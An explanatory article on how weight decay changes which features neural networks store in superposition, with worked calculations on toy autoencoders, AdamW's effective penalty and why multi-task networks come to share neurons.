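# How weight decay affects the features that neural networks store in superposition

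## Features, superposition and weight decay

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one per layer. Each list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Interpretability researchers often treat that point as a mixture of features, which are properties of the input, such as a curve in an image or a plural noun in a sentence. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, with directions that overlap in the space. Weight decay is a routine part of training that shrinks the network's weights a little at every step. The weights determine the features' directions, so shrinking the weights changes which features the network keeps and how much they overlap. It also changes how several tasks share one network.

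### Features as directions

Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. In the Anthropic paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors.

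Let feature i be a number x_i, usually zero, that measures how strongly property i is present in an input. The network represents this feature by a vector w_i in the hidden space, called its representation vector. When several features are active, the hidden state is the sum x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + …. In the standard example, from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

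To read feature i back, a later layer takes the dot product of the hidden state with w_i. If the representation vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, this returns exactly x_i. An m-dimensional space has room for only m perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are almost perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with m. Almost perpendicular vectors still have small non-zero dot products, so every other active feature j adds an unwanted term (w_i · w_j) x_j, called interference, to the reading of feature i.

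Superposition matters to people who interpret networks because it may explain why single neurons often have no clear meaning. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. They list superposition as one of several possible causes. Another is that the features are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

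Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions, so each feature can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper. When every feature was active in every input, the network gave the two most important features arrows at right angles and left out the other three, whose arrows had length zero. The researchers then raised the sparsity, the share of inputs in which a given feature is zero. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features appeared as two pairs of opposite arrows, and the fifth was still absent. At 90%, all five appeared, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

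The network behind this picture is an autoencoder, meaning that its task is to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It consists of two lines:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of n feature values, and W is an m × n matrix, with m smaller than n. Column i of W is the representation vector w_i, so h = Wx is the sum of vectors described earlier. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b contains one adjustable constant per feature. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, and y is the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs at random, making feature i active with probability p_i and drawing its value uniformly between 0 and 1 when it was active. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error (x_i − y_i)²,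 weighted by the importance of each feature and summed over features and inputs.

For a single feature, the two lines combine into

y_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² x_i + interference + b_i),

where the interference is the sum of (w_i · w_j) x_j over all other features j. The squared length ‖w_i‖² determines how much of the feature comes back. A length near 1 means that the network has stored the feature, and a length near 0 that it has not.

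When five feature vectors form a regular pentagon, the ReLU and the bias can remove interference between them. Suppose that each vector has length 1, the bias is zero, and only feature 1 is active, at full strength. Before the ReLU, the output for feature 1 is 1. The other four outputs should be zero, but they are 0.31 for the two neighbours, 72 degrees away, and −0.81 for the two far vectors, 144 degrees away. The ReLU turns both negative values into zero, so negative interference is harmless here. It lets the positive values through, but a bias of −0.31 brings those down to zero as well.

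That bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening its vectors. With a length of about 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the reading for feature 1 returns to 1 and the other four readings are 0. This correction is exact only when the feature is at its full strength of 1, and an input of 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with a pentagon do choose a slightly negative bias and vectors somewhat longer than 1. Filtering out interference this way therefore requires longer vectors, while weight decay pushes vectors to be shorter.

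Superposition works only while few features are active together. If features 1 and 3 of the pentagon are both fully active, with length 1 and no bias, each lowers the other's output by 0.81, to 0.19. With five independent features that are each active in 10% of inputs, two or more are active together in about 8% of inputs. If each is active in half of the inputs, this rises to 81%. Sparsity therefore favours superposition. The ReLU is also necessary. Without it, negative interference causes errors just as positive interference does, and Elhage and colleagues note that storing more than m features is then never worthwhile.

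### The two forms of weight decay

The older way to think of weight decay is as a penalty added to the loss L. Training then minimises L + λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the toy autoencoder, this sum is also the total of the squared lengths of the feature vectors, which Elhage and colleagues use as a rough count of stored features. The penalty has gradient 2λW, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η (the step size) subtracts 2ηλW from the weights, in addition to the update from the loss. This shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction per step, and a weight keeps its size only if the update from the loss offsets the shrinkage.

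The other form leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights directly, as a separate part of the step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two forms are the same thing for plain stochastic gradient descent, once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, and that they differ for optimisers such as Adam. Adam divides the gradient of each weight by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. A penalty in the loss passes through this division too, so weights with large gradients decay less. Momentum, which averages gradients over past steps, already breaks the equivalence, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025). Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy was AdamW, which applies the division to the gradient of the loss and not to the decay:

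new weight = old weight − η × (smoothed gradient / gradient size) − η × λ × old weight

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a typical value for training language models. This example uses that value with a weight of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.001, a smoothed gradient of 0.05 and a running gradient size of 0.1.

- The loss moves the weight by 0.001 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.0005.
- The decay moves it by 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005.
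- The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0005 − 0.00005 = 0.49945.

Suppose the decay is instead added to the loss as a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖², whose gradient for this weight is 0.05. After Adam's division, the penalty shrinks the weight by 0.0005, ten times as much as with AdamW. Another weight of 0.5 with a gradient size of 10 would shrink by 0.000005, a tenth as much as with AdamW, which shrinks both weights by 0.00005.

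A shrinkage of one part in ten thousand per step adds up over many training steps. A weight whose decay the loss gradient no longer counteracts halves in about 6,900 steps. Comparing values of λ across papers needs care because some penalties include the factor ½ and others do not, and in Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula the decay is λ times the weight, without the learning rate.

### Several tasks in one network

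Much of the evidence on weight decay and sharing comes from networks that learn several tasks at once. These networks usually have a shared trunk with task heads. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the trunk as a feature extractor common to all tasks, followed by a separate output branch for each. According to *ATE-SG* (2023), the trunk encodes the input once, and each head then decodes the result independently of the others.

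In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trains a two-layer Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on two tasks at once. The model receives two whole numbers between 0 and 96. One head must give their sum modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97), and the other must give their product modulo 97. Each head is a single linear map from the shared trunk's 128 numbers to the 97 possible answers. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so each task's loss adjusts only the trunk and that task's head.

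Networks of this kind often show grokking, an abrupt rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data almost perfectly. The network first memorises its training examples and later also gives correct answers to examples it never saw.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*. In their most striking run, they trained a network on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out equations took close to a million steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it. But when they compared training methods on another task, weight decay helped the most, more than halving the data needed relative to most of the alternatives. They usually set λ to 1, ten times the value in the worked example.

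In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and proposed an explanation based on the size of the weights. The training loss typically looks like an L when plotted against the norm of the weights, and the test loss looks like a U. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its test loss is still high. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which moves the network towards the norm where the test loss is lowest.

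### Three meanings of sharing

Papers on weight decay use "sharing" and "superposition" for three different things, and the differences matter for what follows.

In the kind of superposition shown by the pentagon, feature vectors overlap, so w_i · w_j is not zero and reading one feature picks up part of another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found evidence that weight decay reduces this superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, they trained a model similar to the toy autoencoder at many strengths of weight decay. Under strong decay, the number of features with vectors longer than ½ was roughly the number of dimensions, so there was little overlap. At low settings, including negative ones that pull every vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all features and they overlapped heavily.

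Each neuron in the last hidden layer has one output weight per task, and tasks share the neuron if more than one of those weights is non-zero. Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, showed mathematically that weight decay favours solutions in which each neuron contributes to every output over solutions that give each output its own neurons. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) describes the outcome as a few neurons that contribute to all tasks. Neuron sharing doesn't require superposition, since two tasks can share a neuron that detects exactly one feature. Superposition doesn't require neuron sharing either, since a network with a single task can store features in superposition, for example as a pentagon.

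Xu uses the term "parameter-space superposition" for something distinct from the superposition of features. Parameter space has one dimension for each of the network's weights, about 300,000 in the example above, and a direction in it is a joint change to many weights. Xu recorded the path that the weights took during training and found that a handful of directions along it were enough to rebuild a network that performs every task. Xu interprets this as several learned algorithms coexisting in overlapping directions, and calls weight decay a "compression pressure" because stronger decay generally reduced the number of directions. The overlap is less certain than the number of directions, because Xu measured the number and inferred the overlap from it.

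Researchers have reported that weight decay reduces the overlap of feature vectors and increases both the sharing of neurons and the packing of algorithms into few directions. These reports could all be right, because they describe different kinds of sharing. It is unclear whether the pressure towards small weights produces all three effects or whether some depend on the particular networks and tasks studied.

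## What it costs a network to store a feature

Of these effects, the one on feature vectors is the easiest to work out by hand. For the toy autoencoder without its ReLU, Elhage and colleagues describe the loss as roughly the sum of two parts:

Σ I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ I_j (w_i · w_j)²

Here I_i is the importance of feature i, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term falls as a feature's vector approaches length 1, and Elhage and colleagues call this reduction the feature benefit. The second term is interference. Weight decay applied as a penalty adds a third term, λ Σ ‖w_i‖². This term depends only on the vectors' lengths, so shortening either of two overlapping vectors reduces it, but rotating them apart does not.

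The following calculations illustrate which features weight decay removes and why. They use simplified inputs and compare only a few hand-picked arrangements of vectors, so a trained network may not match their exact numbers.

### One feature on its own

Suppose that a network has a single feature and a whole dimension free for it. The feature is active with probability p, and its strength when active is v. Let q be the squared length of its vector. Ignoring the bias, the network returns qv when the true value is v, so its average squared error is p E[v²] (1 − q)², where E[v²] is the average of v² over the inputs in which the feature is active. With the penalty, the network minimises

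p E[v²] (1 − q)² + λq.

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = 1 − λ / (2p E[v²]).

A squared length cannot be negative, so when p is at most λ / (2E[v²]), the best choice is q = 0 and the network drops the feature.

Liu and colleagues drew the strengths uniformly between 0 and 2, which makes E[v²] equal to 4/3. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is p = 0.0375. A feature that appears in fewer than 3.75% of inputs is not worth storing, even though it has a dimension to itself. A feature slightly above the threshold is stored, but weakly. At p = 0.05, q is 0.25, so the network returns a quarter of the feature's true strength. At p = 0.1 it returns 62.5%, and at p = 0.5 it returns 92.5%.

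This penalty can remove a feature completely, although penalties on squared weights usually shrink a weight without bringing it to zero. This happens because the toy network uses the same vector to write the feature into the hidden space and to read it back, so a vector of length 0.1 returns only 1% of the feature. For short vectors, the error falls by about 2p E[v²] times the squared length, while the penalty is λ times the squared length. If λ is the larger factor, even a small increase in length from zero adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, and further increases reduce the error even less relative to the penalty.

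Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this result for autoencoders without a ReLU. It applies to the principal directions of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If σ² is the sum of the squared data values along one of these directions, the best network multiplies that direction by 1 − λ/σ² when σ² is above λ and discards it otherwise. The threshold is λ, rather than λ/2 as in the one-feature calculation, because their network has separate matrices for writing and reading and the penalty applies to both. For a single input number, they also showed that if the penalty applies to the product of the two matrices instead, the factor is 1/(1 + λ/σ²), which is never zero.

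Importance enters the threshold in the same way as frequency. If the error on a feature counts I times, the network drops the feature when

I × p × E[v²] ≤ λ/2.

A feature that is twice as important can therefore be half as frequent and still be stored. Elhage and colleagues ran an experiment without weight decay in which feature i had an importance of 0.7^i and strengths were drawn between 0 and 1, for which E[v²] is 1/3. If each feature were active in 10% of inputs and weight decay were added with λ = 0.001, the threshold would be an importance of 0.015. Ignoring interference, only the first eleven features, counting from i = 1, would exceed it.

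If the penalty includes the factor ½, as in Loshchilov and Hutter's work, the frequency threshold in the first example halves to 0.019. Some papers divide the error by the number of features. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) does this with 10,000 features, so adding a penalty of 0.00001‖W‖² to its loss would have the same effect as λ = 0.1 has here.

### Two features in one dimension

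Now suppose that two equally frequent, independent features must share one dimension. The network can give them opposite vectors of length 1, so that the hidden state is x_1 − x_2. The outputs are then ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). If only one feature is active, the network returns both values exactly. If both are active, it returns the difference for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one, so each output is wrong by the strength of the weaker feature. For strengths between 0 and 2, the average square of the weaker strength is 2/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss summed over the two outputs is (4/3)p².

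The network can instead store one feature perfectly and leave the other out. Its best output for the missing feature is a constant equal to the feature's average value, p, which the bias provides. Guo and colleagues calculate the remaining error as the feature's variance, which is (4/3)p − p² for these strengths.

Without weight decay, the opposite pair has the lower loss when (4/3)p² is less than (4/3)p − p², which holds for p below 4/7. The advantage is large for rare features, because the gain from storing the second feature is proportional to p, while the damage from interference is proportional to p². Guo and colleagues use this comparison to show that a network with many rare, independent features can always reach a lower loss by storing more features than it has dimensions.

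With the penalty, the pair pays 2λ and the single feature pays λ. The pair therefore has the lower total only when

λ < (4/3)p − (7/3)p².

At p = 0.05, the pair has the lower total only when λ is below about 0.061. At λ = 0.1, it has the lower total only for p between about 0.09 and 0.48, and for λ above 0.19 it never does. Making the features rarer always favours superposition without weight decay, but with weight decay this is true only up to a point, because storing a very rare feature reduces the error by less than its vector adds to the weight decay penalty.

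These numbers assume vectors of length 1, but the penalty would shorten them. If the vectors in both arrangements can shrink, and stored features are still read without a bias, the boundary at p = 0.05 moves from 0.061 to about 0.10. The vectors at that boundary are about half their original length.

A blog post, *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, covers the same two-feature network with importance weights, strengths between 0 and 1 and no bias. It compares the losses of four arrangements: either feature alone, the opposite pair, and an empty network with both weights at zero. When features are rare and λ is small, the pair has the lowest loss over a wide range of importances. As λ rises towards 0.1, this region shrinks, and the empty network has the lowest loss where features are rarest. The post's trained networks agree only roughly with the calculation. One likely reason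 is that the calculation allows only weights of size 0 or 1, while training can also produce sizes in between.

### A price per feature

In both calculations, a stored feature with a vector of length 1 adds λ to the loss, whether or not it has a dimension to itself. Four such features add 4λ whether they occupy four dimensions or share two dimensions as two opposite pairs. The squared-norm penalty therefore depends on how many features are stored, not how many dimensions they use, so a network cannot lower it by freeing a dimension. The network can lower the penalty only by shortening vectors, which harms its performance least when the vectors belong to rare and unimportant features.

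Weight decay can still reduce superposition, because storing an overlapping feature reduces the loss by less than storing one with its own dimension. The table compares the two for a feature whose vector has length 1 and whose strength is between 0 and 2. Each entry is the value of λ above which the feature is no longer worth storing.

| Frequency p | Feature with its own dimension | Second feature of an opposite pair |
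|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.0131 |
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.190 |

For rare features, the two columns are almost the same. These features interfere with each other so seldom that it hardly affects whether the network keeps them, and weight decay removes them because they are rare. At p = 0.3, overlap matters much more, and there is a wide range of λ in which a network would keep a feature that has its own dimension but drop one that shares a dimension. Features stored in superposition are often rare as well, so rarity and overlap can both make the network more likely to drop them.

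Some arrangements also have a penalty of more than λ per feature. The pentagon from the first section needs vectors of length 1.20 for the bias to filter out interference between neighbouring vectors. Their total squared length is then about 7.2, compared with 5 for five vectors of length 1, so filtering raises the penalty by about 45%. The opposite pair avoids this increase because its interference is always negative, so the ReLU removes it without a bias.

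The penalty per feature depends on the assumptions that features are independent and that the network uses a single matrix for writing and reading them. When features are correlated, a network may have a solution that uses fewer directions and has a smaller penalty. In a network with hidden neurons, the penalty works out as an amount per neuron instead.

### How much many vectors must overlap

An opposite pair interferes only with itself. When a network stores thousands of features, each vector overlaps with many others, and the Welch bound sets a minimum for how much. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, at least one pair must have a dot product whose size is no less than

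√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

The proof starts from the n × n table of all the dot products, WᵀW. Each of the n diagonal entries is a vector's dot product with itself, which is 1. Because the vectors lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to n. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This sum is at least n²/m, its value when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n for the n(n − 1) other entries. Their average square is therefore at least (n − m) / (m(n − 1)), and the largest of them in absolute value is at least the square root of that average.

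Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note that vectors reach this minimum exactly when they form an equiangular tight frame, a balanced arrangement in which every pair overlaps by the same amount. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have dot products of size 0.5, which equals the bound. Liu and colleagues point out that such an arrangement can exist only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2, which is three in a plane, so the five vectors of a pentagon cannot form one. The pentagon's largest overlap is 0.81, while the bound for five vectors in two dimensions is 0.61. But the average of its squared overlaps is 0.375, which is as small as the proof allows.

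When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m. Adding still more features hardly changes the minimum overlap of each pair, but it does increase the number of features that are active together. Guo and colleagues estimate the variance of the interference on one feature by multiplying three numbers:

- the number of active features that the network has stored
- the average squared strength of an active feature
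- the minimum average squared overlap, (n − m) / (m(n − 1)), where n now counts only the stored features

If a network stores 10,000 features and 50 are active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 2, the variance of the interference in 1,000 dimensions is 50 × 4/3 × 0.0009 = 0.06. Typical interference is therefore about 0.24, compared with an average feature strength of 1. In 100 dimensions it is about 0.81, nearly as large as the average feature strength.

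Weight decay can reduce this interference even though the penalty does not depend on overlap. If weight decay removes half of the 10,000 features in the 1,000-dimensional example, and 25 of the remaining features are active at a time, typical interference falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Almost all of the reduction comes from summing over fewer active features, because the minimum squared overlap per pair falls only from 0.0009 to 0.0008.

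Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied how many features can be active before it becomes impossible to identify which ones are, treating each feature as either present or absent. If the active features are chosen at random and the vectors are well spread out, the limit is on the order of m/log n. In the worst case, with an equiangular tight frame, it is only about √m. The limit is higher for randomly chosen features because their overlaps partly cancel. In the worst case, the overlaps all shift a reading in the same direction, so about √m overlaps of size 1/√m add up to the reading an active feature would produce.

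### Why AdamW need not follow these thresholds

All the thresholds above assume that weight decay is a penalty in the loss, but AdamW shrinks the weights directly. Loshchilov and Hutter found an equivalent penalty for the simplified case where the optimiser's rescaling of the gradients stays fixed during training. This penalty multiplies each squared weight by the weight's typical gradient size. The weights of a rare feature often have small gradients, which gives them a smaller effective λ than other weights.

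The difference is clearest when each step uses the whole dataset, so that gradients do not fluctuate at random. Suppose the vector of the single feature again has one coordinate, currently 0.5. If the feature is very rare, the loss gradient is tiny. Under a penalty, this gradient is too small to offset the decay, so the weight shrinks to zero. AdamW divides the loss gradient by its typical size, so a steady gradient moves the weight by about the learning rate η, however small the gradient is. The decay, with λ = 0.1, moves it back by only 0.05η. The weight therefore grows towards 1, regardless of the feature's frequency.

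Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when training on the whole dataset, then under mild conditions on its settings, it converges to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a constrained minimum of the original loss. The loss has no penalty term, and the constraint is that no weight is larger than 1/λ in size. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, far above the weights that the toy autoencoder needs. The theorem therefore includes no penalty for each stored feature and no minimum frequency for storing one. It also doesn't guarantee that the network stores every feature. If a feature's vector is zero and it receives no interference, its gradient is also zero, so a network without that feature can satisfy the conditions.

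The result is less clear when networks train on small random batches, as they usually do. The gradient of a rare feature is zero in many batches and large in a few, so its typical size can be much larger than its average. After the gradient is divided by its typical size, the average pull of the loss may be far smaller than η, and decay can outweigh it. Liu and colleagues varied weight decay in experiments that used random batches and a modified AdamW with direct shrinkage. The thresholds calculated here can help explain the direction of their results, but not the value of λ at which a particular feature disappears.

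Adam's division can also work against rare items without any weight decay. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studied the output layer of language models, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). When a rare token appears, it produces a large gradient that should raise its probability, but that gradient also immediately increases the running size by which Adam divides, so the upward step is small. In the long gap before the token next appears, the running size falls, so the small steps that lower its probability grow.

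Kar calculated where these steps balance for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and a token that appears at regular intervals. The token's final probability is about κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times its true frequency, where κ is the average number of training steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the running size fades. This factor is 77% for κ = 1 and 3.4% for κ = 10. With typical settings and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about one in 82,000. In Kar's simulations with random intervals, the bias at large κ was stronger than the formula predicts, while plain gradient descent showed almost none. A rare token's weak representation therefore doesn't prove that weight decay caused it.

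Comparing models that differ only in weight decay avoids this problem. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports such a comparison between versions of Apple's 270-million-parameter OpenELM model. As weight decay increased, the loss on frequent tokens barely changed, while the loss on rare tokens rose significantly. This agrees with the prediction that weight decay eliminates rare features first, although the experiment measured how well the models predicted tokens, not the lengths of feature vectors.

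## Why weight decay makes tasks share neurons

The penalty in the toy autoencoder comes to a fixed amount per stored feature. In a network with a layer of ReLU neurons and several outputs, it comes to an amount per neuron, and one neuron that contributes to three tasks can add less than three neurons that contribute to one task each. Shenouda and colleagues worked out this saving for a network with one hidden layer and T outputs, one per task:

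f(x) = Σ v_k ReLU(w_k · x)

Training minimises the loss plus the penalty (λ/2) Σ (‖w_k‖² + ‖v_k‖²). Here w_k contains the input weights and bias of neuron k, and v_k contains its output weights, one for each task. In the autoencoder, w stood for a feature's vector instead.

### From squared weights to a sum of norms

Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights doubles its output, and halving its output weights cancels the change. The same function can therefore have many different weight decay penalties. If a neuron's input weights have norm 4 and its output weights have norm 1, the penalty, half the sum of the squared weights, is 8.5. Rescaling the weights so that both norms are 2 keeps the function the same but lowers the penalty to 4.

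At a minimum of the penalised loss, each ReLU neuron must have input and output weights of equal norm. If the two norms, a and b, differed, rescaling the neuron could make them equal without changing their product ab or the unpenalised loss. This would lower the neuron's penalty, ½(a² + b²), which is at least ab and equals ab only when a = b. This result is the neural balance theorem, which *PathProx* (2022) proves with the same rescaling argument. It holds in networks of any architecture, for any neuron whose output scales in proportion to its input. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) shows that it also holds when the penalty leaves out the biases.

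At the minimum, the penalty is therefore λ Σ ‖w_k‖ ‖v_k‖. Rescaling every neuron so that its input weights have norm 1 moves the whole product into the output weights, and the penalty becomes

λ Σ ‖v_k‖, with ‖w_k‖ = 1 for every neuron.

Statisticians call this penalty the multi-task lasso and use it to select one small set of predictors for several regressions at once. Because the norm is not squared, the penalty can remove a neuron completely. Shrinking ‖v_k‖ from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty by 0.1λ, whereas it would lower a penalty of (λ/2)‖v_k‖² by only 0.005λ. The norm also penalizes a neuron's output weights as a group, so a neuron typically contributes either to all tasks or to none.

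### How much sharing saves

Suppose three tasks each need an output weight of 1 on the same neuron. If they share it, v = (1, 1, 1) and the penalty is √3 λ, or about 1.73λ. If each task has its own copy of the neuron, the total penalty is 3λ. For T tasks, the penalty is √T λ with a shared neuron and Tλ with separate copies, so 100 tasks add 10λ if they share and 100λ if they don't.

Most of the reduction in the penalty comes from having one set of input weights instead of three. Three separate copies have three sets of input weights and three output weights, all of norm 1, for a total penalty of ½ × 6 = 3. Before rebalancing, the shared neuron has one set of input weights and the same three output weights, for a total of ½ × 4 = 2. Rebalancing lowers this to 1.73. A squared penalty on the output weights alone would not favor sharing.

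Tasks can also share a neuron unequally. If one task has a weight of 1 on a neuron and a second has a weight of 0.1, the shared neuron adds 1.005λ to the penalty, compared with 1.1λ if each task had its own copy. The second task adds almost nothing to the penalty because the first already uses the neuron heavily.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived the same penalty for an auxiliary task and a main task, and described a trade-off between reusing features and keeping their number small. If the auxiliary task doesn't use a neuron, a main-task weight of size u adds λu to the penalty, which favours using few such neurons. If the auxiliary task has a weight a on the neuron that is much larger than u, the main-task weight adds only about λu²/(2a). The main task can therefore reuse the neuron with little added penalty, but the penalty also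 does little to push the main-task weight to zero.

Sharing neurons does not reduce the penalty when tasks need different input directions. Suppose one task is to compute ReLU(x_1) and another is to compute ReLU(x_2), where x_1 and x_2 are independent inputs. A neuron sends the same function of the input to every task, scaled by that task's weight, so one neuron cannot compute both. The network needs two neurons, with a total penalty of 2λ. Connecting either neuron to the other task would increase both the error and the penalty.

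Sharing a neuron can raise the error when the input directions are similar but not identical. Shenouda and colleagues consider two neurons that contribute to separate groups of tasks. They remove the first neuron and add its output weights to the second's. The penalty falls by λ(‖v_1‖ + ‖v_2‖ − ‖v_1 + v_2‖), which doesn't depend on the angle between the input directions. Any increase in error shrinks to zero as the directions approach each other, so merging the neurons must lower the sum of error and penalty when the directions are close enough. How close they need to be depends on λ and the data.

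For example, suppose two tasks each need a weight of 1 on their own neuron, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the average squared error summed over the tasks. Merging the two neurons reduces the weight decay penalty by 0.59λ. At λ = 0.1, this reduction outweighs the added error when the neurons' input directions are less than about 20 degrees apart, but at λ = 0.001 they must be within about 2 degrees.

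### How many neurons are enough

Shenouda and colleagues also proved a representer theorem that limits how many neurons the best solution needs. For N training examples and T tasks, some network with at most N² or NT neurons, whichever is smaller, is as good as any wider network. With 50 examples and 3 tasks, 150 neurons are enough. With 50 examples and 1,000 tasks, the limit is 2,500 rather than 50,000, because N² doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

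Researchers tested neuron sharing on 50 random points in two dimensions. A randomly initialised network with five neurons generated three labels for each point. The researchers then trained three new networks on these labels, each starting with 150 neurons. One used weight decay, one used a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and one used no penalty. Training ran for two million steps of Adam on the full dataset, and each penalty was as strong as it could be while the network still fitted the data. The researchers counted a neuron as active if the absolute values of its output weights, after rescaling, added up to more than 0.001.

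| Training | λ | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.000001 | 5 |
| Absolute-value penalty | 0.000000001 | 85 |
| No penalty | none | 130 |

All five neurons in the network with weight decay contributed to all three outputs, as the theory predicts. But the test favoured sharing. The labels came from a network whose outputs already shared five neurons, so a small shared solution was available. The experiment didn't include tasks that need different neurons.

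The theory also gives a way to shrink trained networks. The method keeps a layer's neurons as they are and searches for output weights with the smallest sum of norms that still produce the same outputs. It was tested on the last hidden layer of two image classifiers, VGG-19 and AlexNet. In VGG-19, it reduced 512 neurons to 99, and test accuracy fell from 93.91% to 93.90%. In AlexNet, it reduced 4,096 neurons to 555, and accuracy fell from 72.17% to 72.14%.

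The AlexNet result also indicates that ordinary training had not reached the minimum of the penalised loss. After compression, the sum of the network's squared weights was 16% lower and its training loss was slightly lower, so the penalised loss had fallen.

### Why unrelated tasks can share neurons

In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak compared networks trained on several tasks with networks trained on each task separately. The tasks have the same inputs but different labels, which need not be related. They studied networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

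Their most complete result is for networks whose input is a single number. Each output is then a line with bends. Every neuron produces a bend at one position, and its output weights are the changes of slope there, one per task. A separate, unpenalized connection from input to output adds a straight line. The total penalty is found by taking the norm of the slope changes at each bend and adding these norms together.

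Tasks A and B have the same four inputs, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Task A has the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, and task B has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1. On its own, task A has many equally good solutions. One joins the points with straight lines of slopes −1, 0 and 1, which gives two bends of size 1. Another is a V that passes through all four points, with one bend of size 2 at 1.5. Both have a penalty of 2, and which one training finds may depend on the initial weights.

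Adding task B breaks the tie between the two solutions for task A. Task B requires slope changes of 1 at input 1 and −1 at input 2. The table compares the two solutions when one network must fit both tasks.

| Solution for task A | Slope changes for A and B | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between points | (1, 1) at 1; (1, −1) at 2 | √2 + √2 = 2.83 |
| One V | (0, 1) at 1; (2, 0) at 1.5; (0, −1) at 2 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

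The straight-line solution has a smaller weight penalty because both tasks can use the same two neurons. Nakhleh and colleagues proved that joining the points with straight lines is always a best solution, for any number of tasks. It is the only one unless the vectors of slope changes (one entry per task) at two neighbouring interior points are both non-zero and point in the same direction. With one task, this exception is common because it only requires two successive bends of the same sign. With two or more tasks and labels drawn from a continuous distribution, the exception has probability zero.

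The result therefore doesn't depend on the tasks being similar. Two identical copies of task A would leave the tie in place, since their slope changes would be (1, 1) at both points. Unrelated tasks can share neurons here because they have the same inputs and the data fix each function only at those inputs, so the network can put the bends of all tasks in the same places. It can't do this for tasks that must respond to different input directions, such as ReLU(x_1) and ReLU(x_2).

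Sharing neurons is also different from using as few as possible. Task A could use one neuron when trained alone, but it uses two when trained with task B. Other penalties may be better for minimizing the number of neurons. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that one family of ℓᵖ penalties does this.

Nakhleh and colleagues trained networks from three random starting points to fit five data points. The networks learned three different functions with the same penalty. When the researchers added a second task with random labels, all three networks joined the points with straight lines.

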